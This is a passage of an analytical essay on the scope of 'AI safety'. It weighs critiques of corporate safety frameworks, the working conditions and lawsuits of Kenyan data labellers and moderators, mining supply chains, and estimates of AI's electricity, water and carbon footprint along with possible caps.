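The car industry is an older example. *Unsafe at any AUC* takes its name from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. Nader criticised an industry-backed view that blamed crashes on reckless drivers, poor roads and weak policing. This view allowed carmakers to talk constantly about safety without changing their cars.

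*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) examines the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and specify what the company will do if a model crosses one. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, society's current values determine how much risk is tolerable, but in these frameworks the company decides. Meta, for example, commits to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and it decides which levels are acceptable.

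Singhal concludes that the frameworks resemble security more than safety, since they enforce the owner's rules around one component. This slightly overstates the point, because keeping a model away from dangerous tools does reduce risk to the public, as Singhal acknowledges. Singhal's criticism of who sets the limit is stronger, and it would also apply to a company that wrote its own rules on bias or data workers' hours.

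None of these works counts how often companies safety-wash, so they can't show which definition encourages it more. Changing the definition probably matters less than outside checks. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts voluntary codes without changing its business. The paper argues that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the obligation has to come from outside, for instance from a regulator.

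### When safety is the wrong question

Some critics argue that AI raises questions that aren't about safety, however widely safety is defined. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, calls safety an "impoverished comprehensive rubric" for AI ethics, and also rejects trustworthiness and human rights as master concepts. Tasioulas compares a program that diagnoses cancer with one that sentences criminals. Patients may care only that the diagnosis is right, but a defendant could reasonably object to a machine's sentence even if it were fairer than a judge's, because a machine can't answer for its decision or understand what the sentence means to the person serving it.

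The classicist Josiah Ober and Tasioulas develop the argument in *The Lyceum Project*, a white paper for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024). They object that a focus on safety draws attention to the damage AI might do and away from the good it might do. Nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. They also fear that the word "safety" makes political choices look technical. Experts can estimate how many accidents a driverless bus will cause, but the public should decide how much safety to give up for a cheaper service.

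*The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) makes a similar criticism of the wide definition. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, had just called for action on the "full spectrum" of AI risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, warned that even this broad approach would limit reformers to audits, evaluations and reporting requirements. They could ask whether a company monitors its warehouse staff safely, but not whether it should have so much power over them.

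Chen takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, this made violence within the law seem legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising police forces that went on to fill the country's prisons. The analogy is a warning about what can happen, but it doesn't show that safety rules usually have this effect.

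Safety engineering is less closed to the public than these critics suggest. Guide 51 appeals to society's values, and people outside an organisation can take part in the work. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes how Wikipedia's volunteers tested and corrected ORES, its system of models for judging edits, and resolved many biases and errors. But it also cites research finding that American AI companies usually start consultation late, look for commercially useful comments and rarely include people affected by a product they don't use.

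The critics are right about legitimacy. A sentencing program could be illegitimate even if it harmed nobody more than a judge would. This is a reason not to make safety the only aim of AI policy. But Chen also agrees that AI should be safe, and a wide definition of safety leaves room for other aims. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green say in *The Paris AI Summit* that AI designed to help workers will need competition law, government incentives and strong unions. A country can have all of these and also require employers and their suppliers to prevent injuries.

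### What each stopping point costs

Habli and McDermid tested five possible boundaries on six scenarios. The traditional one, limited to physical or mental harm to people and damage to property or the environment, covered only one scenario, a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. The next added discrimination that leads to injury, which brought in a health screening system that works less well on dark skin. Another added direct causes of injury, such as software that weakens trust in doctors' judgement. Their preferred boundary also included indirect causes, such as fake news that undermines confidence in regulators. The broadest covered all six scenarios, but they thought it might overwhelm existing methods.

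Their preferred boundary centres on injury, but it is hard to say how indirect a cause can be and still count. They were unsure whether it included a sentencing program with racial bias. None of their six scenarios concerned how AI is made, so the exercise didn't test the boundary that matters most for data workers. The table lists the main alternatives and adds a boundary that includes how AI is made.

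| The definition stops at | What it adds to the row above | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | – | Most harm from existing systems falls outside it |
| Injury and damage from a system's use, whatever the scale | Car crashes, missed diagnoses, severe distress | A worker injured in making the system doesn't count |
| Injury and damage at any stage, from mining to disposal | Moderators' trauma, depleted aquifers | Buyers need information that suppliers may not have or want to share |
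| The same, plus indirect causes | Fake news that weakens a regulator | There is no clear edge, and the analysis becomes speculative |
| Any harm from making or using AI | Unfair loans, lost privacy, underpaid work | Some harms have no agreed measure, and political disputes are more likely |
| Every value that AI affects | Legitimacy, democratic control, benefits missed | "Safe" no longer means anything different from "good" |

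The third row is the easiest to defend. It uses kinds of harm that engineers already recognise, and it doesn't depend on whether the injured person is a customer or a contractor in another country. It can include bias when bias leads to injury, as it did in the American healthcare program.

But someone who unfairly loses a job or a mortgage because of an algorithm would have to rely on discrimination law or consumer protection instead of AI safety. That is a reasonable division of labour in a country that enforces those laws, but where they aren't enforced, people harmed in this way could have no protection.

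## What would safe creation mean for the people who make AI?

If AI safety covers injury at every stage of a system's life, it covers injury to the people who prepare the system's data. Many of them work for outsourcing firms in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. They complain of psychological injury, which safety engineers recognise, but also of low pay, secrecy and unfair dismissal, which are usually matters for labour law.

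### What data workers do

To label images for a self-driving car, a worker draws boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, traces lane markings and marks the pixels that show drivable road. Coldicutt and colleagues add that workers label three-dimensional maps from laser sensors so that the car can judge distances. The developer then trains a model to produce the same kinds of labels for new images.

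Work on chatbots requires more judgement. According to a statement by Anthropic that appears in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), data workers choose the better of a model's outputs, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria and test the model adversarially. For this testing, a worker writes prompts meant to make the model misbehave, such as requests for poison recipes disguised as fiction, and records which ones succeed.

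Other workers read or watch violent and sexual material and label it by type so that the developer can train a filter to recognise it. Moderators on social media sites such as Facebook also help to make AI. They make similar decisions about posts that users have reported, and Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, point out that these decisions become training data for automatic detection systems.

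Some of the work continues after release. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, which let customers leave without queuing at a till, seemed fully automated, but about 1,000 people in India reviewed most of the transactions.

### From developer to worker

Developers often buy this work from a business process outsourcing company, or BPO, which also runs services such as call centres. The developer decides what it wants labelled, how accurately and by when. The BPO hires and supervises the workers. Its managers track the workers' time and accuracy, and may dismiss people who fall short or cut their pay. A manager in Nairobi may therefore be enforcing a quota that comes from a contract with a company in California.

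Each link gives someone a reason to pass on responsibility. Anthropic's statement makes the data work platforms "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". This is normal in outsourcing, but it leaves working conditions to firms that don't set the price or the deadline. The BPO can reply that its client chose the material and the pace. Workers may not know who the client is. Coldicutt and colleagues describe Chinese companies that recruit Kenyan labellers through WhatsApp groups, without giving them formal contracts or telling them which company they work for.

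Clients can also use their power to improve conditions. Pidoux and colleagues cite research in which BPOs improved conditions after outsiders, particularly clients, intervened. But a client can also end the work. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* recounts how workers at Sama, an outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, spoke to two Swedish newspapers in February 2026 about footage they had been labelling to train Meta's AI. The footage came from Meta's smart glasses and showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract, saying that Sama didn't meet its standards. Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026).

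The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the workers lost their jobs because of their disclosures. Sama said it had tried to keep the contract and had followed Kenya's Employment Act, according to TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026).

### Pay, contracts and secrecy

Reported pay varies by a factor of more than a hundred. The Kenyan labellers hired through WhatsApp earned as little as $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours, or about 45 cents an hour. Kenyans who classified disturbing text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour, according to a *Time* investigation that Pidoux and colleagues cite. Three Americans with biomedical training earned $50 an hour checking medical text for *MedFabric* (2026), a small research project on detecting fabricated statements. These figures come from different years and from countries with very different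 living costs, so they don't establish an average.

Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 large firms that do data work across 43 African countries, mostly for North American and European clients, and surveyed 81 workers. They found short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages, with similar patterns across companies and countries. Five of the eight researchers are on the steering committee of the African Content Moderators Union, and the team wrote the questionnaire to serve unions' organising goals. This probably helped them ask about the right problems. But 81 workers can't represent the industry across a continent, and people who respond to a union's survey may have had worse experiences than their colleagues.

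*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar weakness. It surveyed Kenyan data workers in December 2025 through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective, so its sample wasn't random. Nobody has a complete list of data workers to draw a random sample from, and the companies that could compile one have little reason to.

Company documents avoid part of this problem. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The law can apply to workers in Africa if their employer is established in the European Union or moves their data into or out of it. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, used this right to obtain moderators' employment records in four cases from Kenya and Nigeria. They recovered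 contracts and non-disclosure agreements that the moderators had signed but never received copies of. The contracts didn't describe what the work would involve.

These documents come from the employers, so they are strong evidence of what these workers agreed to, but four cases can't show how common such contracts are. A recruit can't weigh a danger that the contract doesn't mention, and a secrecy agreement makes it harder for former moderators to warn new recruits. Tighanimine and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality protocols can also contain training and instructions that make the work more manageable.

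Outside scrutiny has brought some improvement, though not all of it lasted. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, initially found that Sama met none of its thresholds. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but only 3 in the following evaluation. Sama had also promised to make one-year contracts, rather than short rolling ones, the default where possible.

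Data work can be done differently. The 30 annotators for *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset for making AI safer in African languages, signed contracts that stated the purpose of the work and the pay. They also received training and completed trial tasks before starting. *AfriGuard* and *MedFabric* are small academic projects, and a company that needs millions of labels would find their methods expensive.

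Many workers also value the job itself. Pidoux and colleagues write that data workers object to the conditions of the work, not its nature, and want recognition as skilled professionals. All five union members on their team have university degrees. For *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a Nairobi moderator who used to teach science to university students.

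### How strong is the evidence of mental injury?

Good evidence shows that moderation can injure people, but estimates of how often it does so are poor. Tighanimine and colleagues cite 11 works on the mental health effects of exposure to traumatic material. Equidem, a human rights and labour organisation, interviewed 113 data labellers and moderators in several countries for a 2025 report and documented psychological, sexual and economic harm. Such interviews can establish that people suffer and explain how, but they can't give a rate of injury, particularly when an organisation that campaigns on the issue chooses whom to interview.

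A diagnosis would be stronger evidence than a worker's own account. A 2024 lawsuit alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), a news digest. These are one side's claims. Even accurate diagnoses would not show how much of the illness came from the videos, from losing a job or from earlier experiences, since some moderators came from countries at war.

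Clinicians could separate these causes by examining recruits before they start and again a year later, and comparing moderators with people in the same office who label harmless images. That would need the employer's cooperation. The evidence is already enough to justify precautions, because employers don't usually wait for an exact injury rate before putting a guard on a machine.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

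Sama used to do most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa from Nairobi. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there, sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. A judge rejected this argument in February 2023, partly because Meta earns advertising revenue in Kenya (Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*).

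By then the moderation centre was closing. Nothias attributes the decision to Meta, but Sama said it was leaving the business for economic reasons, according to DW's *Kenya*. More than 180 moderators sued in March 2023, alleging that they had been unfairly dismissed and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

In June 2023 a judge made an interim ruling that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did the work using Facebook's software. The judge also ordered Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care, but did not find that the work had made anyone ill. Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supports the moderators, said the ruling could "blow a hole" in the outsourcing model if the court confirmed it after a full hearing.

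The full hearing has been delayed. Mediation failed in October 2023, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go to trial in Kenya. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that Facebook and Sama defended their employment practices.

The labour court postponed its next rulings in February 2026, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and summoned a Meta director for cross-examination, along with witnesses for Sama and for Kenya's occupational safety authorities. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the moderators were then waiting for a hearing date, almost four years after Motaung sued.

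*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. So far the courts have decided whom the moderators can sue, and where, but not whether the work injured them.

### Moderation as a dangerous job

Occupational safety specialists would analyse a moderator's job much as they would a job involving toxic dust. The hazard is the violent or sexual material. Exposure depends on how much of it someone sees, for how long and how disturbing it is. The injury might be post-traumatic stress disorder or depression. In an Associated Press article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, some of the Nairobi moderators said they watched horrific content for eight hours a day and earned 60,000 shillings ($414)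 a month.

Specialists rank controls by strength, from removing the hazard down to treating the injured. Removing the hazard is best because it protects people whether or not they follow the rules.

Developers often choose what they send to labellers, so they can remove some material beforehand. Meta can't stop people from uploading violent videos to Facebook, but it could have kept footage from bathrooms and bedrooms out of the smart glasses project. Developers could also reuse existing labels so that fewer people have to look at the same kind of image.

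**Automation** can block copies of known videos and make the first decision on new ones. It makes mistakes, so people still have to check the difficult cases. Their work may be worse, with fewer harmless posts between the disturbing ones. Dora, the telephone assistant, could cause a similar problem by leaving clinicians with only hard cases. Automation also reduces the number of jobs.

Employers can **limit the hours** each person spends on disturbing material, or alternate it with other labelling. This spreads the exposure across more people without reducing the total. Suppose ten moderators each watch violent posts for eight hours a day, 80 hours in total. A filter that handles three-quarters of the posts cuts the total to 20 hours. Hiring ten more people and halving the shifts leaves it at 80, but each person watches for four hours instead of eight. Shorter shifts help if injuries come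 mainly from long exposure, but much less if a single terrible video can cause one.

Safe creation would include care for workers. Counselling can limit an injury, but it comes after the exposure. Symptoms may appear or persist after a short contract ends, so care that stops on a worker's last day will miss some people who need it.

The table gives rough costs based on the $414 wage. The figure for care assumes one counsellor for every 25 moderators, with each counsellor earning three times a moderator's pay.

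| Control | Main cost | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the material | Less training data, and perhaps a weaker product | The developer, or a data protection regulator |
| Automate | Engineering, computing and wrong decisions about posts | The developer, which owns the software |
| Halve the hours on full pay | $414 a month for each extra moderator | The contractor if its client pays, a union agreement or the law |
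| Provide care | About $50 a month for each moderator | The contractor, the developer or a court |

Halving the hours at a centre with 200 moderators would add about $1 million a year in wages, not counting recruitment and supervision. A contractor on a fixed price might be unable to afford this, but Meta easily could. The developer also has the strongest controls, because it decides which material to send and what its software can do. A safety duty that applied only to the contractor would mostly lead it to offer counselling.

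### Miners and hardware workers

AI also depends on people who mine metals and build computers. More than 70% of the world's cobalt mining takes place in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where more than 40,000 of the miners may be children, some as young as six. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) takes this estimate from a 2021 source. The estimate covers cobalt for every purpose, including phones and car batteries, so it doesn't show how many children work because of AI.

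Processing the metals and assembling chips and servers can also involve exploitative labour, but there is far less research on these workers than on AI's users. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI's effects on well-being. Only 1% examined social harm from AI's supply chain, such as insecure data work and the effects of mining on nearby communities. The review's database search ended in December 2024, so it missed most of the recent work on African moderators.

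A developer has much less control over a mine than over a labelling contract. It usually buys finished chips from a company that bought the metals through several others. It can ask for evidence of where the cobalt came from, but it can't set a miner's hours the way it can set a moderator's quota.

### A safety failure or a labour wrong?

Labour law already covers most of what the Kenyan moderators allege. In their petitions, they accuse the companies of forced labour, human trafficking, discrimination, unlawful termination and harm to mental health. None of these claims requires a new theory of AI. Tighanimine and colleagues compare moderators with early coal miners, whose unions helped to create modern labour law. They also argue that technology companies present their products as unprecedented to avoid existing rules. Calling a moderator's trauma an "AI safety" problem could help the companies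 do this by suggesting that action must wait for new standards, when a labour inspector could act now.

Thomas and colleagues consider a related objection, that these harms are common to many industries and so should be discussed separately from AI. Making a laptop, for example, can involve the same mines and factories. They reply that AI companies should adapt the checks that other industries use on their suppliers. Their reply is a good reason to inspect AI's supply chain, but it also implies that most of the expertise lies outside AI safety.

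Existing law is weakest at deciding who is responsible. Labour law usually places duties on an employer, and Meta has spent years arguing that it isn't one. Governments may also hesitate to enforce the rules. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. But the law can adapt. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has given outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements. Laws on platform work and supply chains may also extend responsibility to clients.

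The safety label is useful because it lets people start with the system instead of the employer. Someone assessing a chatbot can ask how many hours of violent material workers watched to build its filter, who set their quota and whether they can still get treatment, without first settling who employed them. The assessor can also ask these questions before the system is sold, whereas the moderators' lawsuits began after the alleged injuries. One small sign of this approach is that the OECD's database of AI incidents includes the smart glasses case, under the title *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), though software wrote the entry and it doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

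But a safety assessment can miss much of what workers want. When Meta cancelled the smart glasses contract, those workers were no longer exposed to its footage, but 1,108 people faced losing their jobs. An assessor who measured only exposure could have recorded the cancellation as a success.

If AI safety covers injury at any stage, a moderator's psychological injury can therefore reasonably be called both a labour wrong and a safety failure. Low pay, union-busting and unfair dismissal are better left to labour law, though a safety analyst should still consider them as possible causes of injury. Someone whose contract ends next month may hide symptoms in the hope of a renewal, and someone who has seen colleagues dismissed for complaining may not report that the quotas are too high.

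## What would environmental limits mean for AI safety?

Environmental damage from AI may affect a town, an electricity grid or the whole atmosphere, rather than one identifiable person such as an injured content moderator. Much of it comes from data centres that also do other work. If AI safety covers injury and damage at any stage of a system's life, it includes some of this damage, but how much depends on where the damage happens and whether anyone can trace it.

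### Local, grid-wide and global damage

Data centres, mines and chip factories can harm the people who live near them. A data centre's generators pollute the air, its cooling equipment is noisy and may evaporate drinking water, and its buildings take up land. In the United States, slow grid connections have led developers to plan their own gas-fired power plants beside their data centres. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. To supply power reliably, they need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve.

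Data centres can affect everyone who shares their power system. New demand can raise prices where supply is tight, because someone has to pay for more power stations and lines, but it can lower them where there is spare capacity by spreading fixed costs over more customers. AI data centres also create a safety hazard because their demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of a site's capacity within a second. Operators need batteries to smooth out these swings, which could otherwise contribute to a blackout and injure people directly, as higher bills usually don't.

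Global damage includes climate change and the depletion of minerals. A tonne of carbon dioxide contributes equally to climate change wherever it is emitted. A safety assessor can count the tonnes emitted by one data centre but can't identify the people those emissions harm.

### How much electricity does AI use?

According to the IEA, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of world demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew by 17% that year, while global demand grew by 3%. By these figures, data centres accounted for only about 7% of the global increase. Consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

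*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites the best available figure for 2026, a forecast by the research company Gartner. Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh, 31% of it in servers designed for AI. That is about 175 TWh, or roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity.

These totals are estimates. Gartner puts 2025 consumption at 447 TWh, 38 TWh below the IEA's figure. Their forecasts for 2030 differ more, with the IEA expecting 950 TWh and Gartner more than 1,200 TWh. AI's share is even less certain, because ordinary servers also run some AI and the 31% may not include the power used to cool the AI servers.

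Demand is also concentrated in some places, which global averages don't show. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Bahi cites a forecast that their share will reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

### From one prompt to a year of emissions

Companies often describe AI's footprint in terms of a single chatbot question. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used by the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant, including idle backup machines and the data centres' cooling. They found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, less than a television uses in nine seconds. The researchers all work for Google, but outside estimates are similar. Bahi compared five estimates for ordinary chatbots, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours.

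Google's paper doesn't give the number of prompts, so the calculation below uses ChatGPT's. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to TechRound.

1. **Daily electricity:** 0.24 watt-hours × 2.5 billion prompts = 600 megawatt-hours.
2. **Annual electricity:** 600 megawatt-hours × 365 = 219,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.22 TWh.
3. **Annual emissions:** 219 million kilowatt-hours × 345 grams of carbon dioxide = about 76,000 tonnes.

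The 345-gram figure is the 2024 average for the grids that supply Google's data centres. Google prefers a "market-based" figure of 94 grams, which credits it for the clean power it buys. Using that figure would reduce the total to about 21,000 tonnes.

This much electricity is a constant draw of 25 megawatts, while a single large AI data centre can draw more than 100. But the calculation is probably too low. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports an OpenAI executive's statement that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. OpenAI also found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. The calculation also uses the median prompt, but a total requires the mean. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the mean, but the electricity those prompts use is part of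 the total.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column uses power that is 90% cleaner.

| Case | Electricity per year | Emissions at 345 g/kWh | Emissions on cleaner power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts only | 0.22 TWh | 76,000 tonnes | 7,600 tonnes |
| Chat, plus a year of training at 100 megawatts | 1.1 TWh | 378,000 tonnes | 38,000 tonnes |
| 1% of prompts are agent tasks | 1.6 TWh | 547,000 tonnes | 55,000 tonnes |
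| 10% of prompts are agent tasks | 13.9 TWh | 4.8 million tonnes | 480,000 tonnes |

The training figure in the table is only an illustration. It is based on one hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre that does nothing but train models all year, because neither Elsworth and colleagues' measurements nor Bahi's database includes training.

The agent rows assume 150 watt-hours per task, over 600 times as much as a chat prompt. The figure comes from The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96% of the tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, came from the agent re-reading its own earlier work at each step. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of coding agents, found a similar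 share, 94.8%.

Re-reading a token takes less energy than processing a new one, but AI companies don't publish how much less. Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% and got 60 to 290 watt-hours per task. With that range, the table's last row could be from 6 to 27 TWh. Hausfather is also an unusually heavy user, so the average agent task may need far less.

Longer answers can raise energy use even without agents. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that if 10% of queries needed long reasoning, total energy consumption could more than double.

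The estimate for chat alone is about one eight-hundredth of the 175 TWh that Gartner attributes to AI servers. The rest must include training, agents, video, other companies' products and AI that works in the background, but no public source shows how much each uses. Asking people to send fewer chat messages would therefore save very little electricity.

### Efficiency is not a limit

An environmental limit caps a total, such as the tonnes a company may emit in a year or the water a site may take from a river in a day. An efficiency target covers only the resources used for each unit of work, such as watt-hours per prompt, so a company can meet any such target while its total consumption rises.

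AI's total electricity use has grown even as each task has come to need less energy. Google cut the energy for its median prompt by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mainly by improving its models. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

Data centre operators also report power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which divides a site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overheads add only 9% to the electricity its computers use. A site that doubled in size could keep the same PUE. Improving PUE can also increase water use, because cooling a building by evaporating water often takes little energy.

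Water use that is small per prompt can be large at a single data centre. Google's median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of cooling water, about five drops. But a data centre whose computers draw 100 megawatts would consume nearly 2.8 million litres a day at Google's average rate of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. Whether this does any harm depends on the local supply. Google says that new data centres in places with severe water shortages will normally use air cooling, which the average rate can't reflect.

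Efficiency may even cause some of the growth. When a task becomes cheaper, people do more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. They measure it as a share of the saving that disappears:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a developer halves the energy per task. If the number of tasks stays the same, total energy use falls by 50%. If the number of tasks rises by half, the total falls by only 25%, so half the expected saving is lost, a rebound of 50%. If the number of tasks triples, the total rises by half, and the rebound is more than 100%, which is called the Jevons paradox.

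Hausfather thinks the Jevons paradox is happening in AI, where chips have become about 150 times more efficient since 2016. That is plausible but hard to prove, because people also use AI more now that it is much more capable, and the totals don't show how much growth came from each cause.

AI can cause rebounds in other industries too. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a machine learning conference paper, gives the example of self-driving cars. In one study, smoother driving cut a car's operating emissions by 21% on average. But people who can work or sleep in a car may travel further, and estimates of the increase range from 2% to 47%. With a 21% saving per mile, total operating emissions would rise if travel increased by more than about 27%.

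### What a cap could look like

Many arguments for a cap appeal to planetary boundaries. These are scientists' estimates of how far people can alter nine natural processes, such as the climate, freshwater and biodiversity, before the risk of severe and possibly irreversible change becomes high. Pérez-Ortiz adds that some ecological functions have absolute limits, so efficiency can't replace those functions once they are gone.

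Climate scientists can estimate how much room remains within a planetary boundary, but AI's share of it is a political decision. Someone has to decide how much goes to data centres and how much to steel, farming or air conditioning. A government could base the shares on current use, which would reward whoever expanded first, or on social benefit, which people would dispute.

| Level | Example of a cap | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
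|---|---|---|---|
| Site | A daily limit on water use, lower in a drought | One data centre draining a town's supply | The developer may build in another town |
| Firm | A yearly limit on emissions from all the computing a company owns or rents | Moving work from one of its sites to another | Competitors can still expand |
| Sector | A fixed number of emission permits that data centre operators buy and trade | Growth in the national total | Data centres may move abroad |

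A cap on emissions would not necessarily stop the industry from growing. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double, to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. Operators could halve that figure, and so hold emissions at today's level, with fewer data centres, cleaner electricity or both. A cap on water or noise at a particular site is less flexible, because buying solar power elsewhere doesn't reduce the site's water use or noise.

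### Does planetary damage belong to AI safety?

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025 by Germany's professional society for computing, comes close to treating environmental damage as a safety matter. It recommends that before releasing a model, developers assess its environmental effects over its whole life and weigh the harm against the social benefits, so a model that worked perfectly could in principle fail the assessment. The society also wants independent checks to replace companies' own reporting, global rules that respect planetary boundaries, and public participation in how AI develops.

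The assessment explains environmental risk in three stages. A few powerful companies, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy create the conditions for harm. The harm then grows through mechanisms such as rebound and "path dependency", in which early investments make it expensive to change course. The results include exhausted resources, pollution and the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge. This is a useful guide to what an assessor might look for, but it doesn't show how likely or how large the damage is. The researchers say quantification is uncertain, and they used their six interviews, two for each case study, as illustrations rather than evidence.

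The proposed test would also be hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because its benefits and indirect harms are both difficult to predict before release. It would be much easier to test a data centre's direct effects.

Academic research doesn't yet fill the gap. Luna Carmeno and colleagues, whose February 2026 review found little work on harm to people in AI's supply chain, also examined 523 studies of AI's environmental effects. Studies of energy and carbon dioxide made up 72% of the sample. Fewer than 5% of the studies considered water, and only 11% looked at systemic effects such as rebound.

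Of the environmental studies, 82% presented AI's effects as positive. This figure reflects what researchers choose to study more than AI's overall effect. Most of the studies examined particular applications, often ones designed to help the environment, such as software for managing an electricity grid. Of these, 92% were positive, compared with 53% of the studies on systemic effects. The review counts favourable and unfavourable studies, so it can't show whether the benefits outweigh the damage.

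Pérez-Ortiz would keep planetary risk separate from AI safety. In this account, AI safety covers whether a system pursues its intended goals and stays under control, while "planet-centred AI" covers what happens to societies and ecosystems when many people pursue those goals at once. A program that helps an oil company find more oil may follow instructions reliably and be well aligned, but still make climate change worse.

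The distinction is useful, but it relies on a narrow idea of AI safety. Under Habli's engineering definition, an obedient system can still be unsafe. Pérez-Ortiz's stronger reason for separating the two is that they need different methods, much as the York researchers argued about systemic harm. Pérez-Ortiz also claims that systems built for narrow efficiency are more likely to worsen instability in complex social and natural systems than to reduce it. Others could test this claim, but the paper includes no test of it.

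### The case for leaving it to energy policy

According to the IEA, even if data centres' emissions double by 2035, they will make up only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. A less favourable projection in IEA slides (2025) is up to 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of all energy emissions. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the IEA forecasts that electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026, driven by industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning as well as data centres.

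AI might save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. That is more than 3,600 TWh, several times what data centres are likely to need. The estimate depends on companies overcoming barriers such as a shortage of digital skills. The IEA also calculates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving. The possible savings are a good reason to encourage those uses, but they don't justify the electricity used for unrelated ones.

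The IEA concludes that energy policies and technologies will affect energy demand much more than any AI-driven growth will. A carbon price or a rule that closes coal plants applies to every user of electricity, from data centres to aluminium smelters. If a country already limits total emissions from its power stations and lets them trade permits, a special cap on AI might not reduce emissions, because a data centre that uses less power leaves more permits for others.

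This is a persuasive argument against making AI safety specialists responsible for the climate, but it works best in countries with strong climate policies, and much of the planned on-site generation in the United States will burn gas. It also barely addresses local problems such as noisy generators and falling water tables. Those need local rules, which planning and environmental authorities already know how to write. Safety assessors can help by asking where a system runs and whether the site stays within its limits, without having to decide how much AI the environment can sustain.

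### Who is demanding limits?

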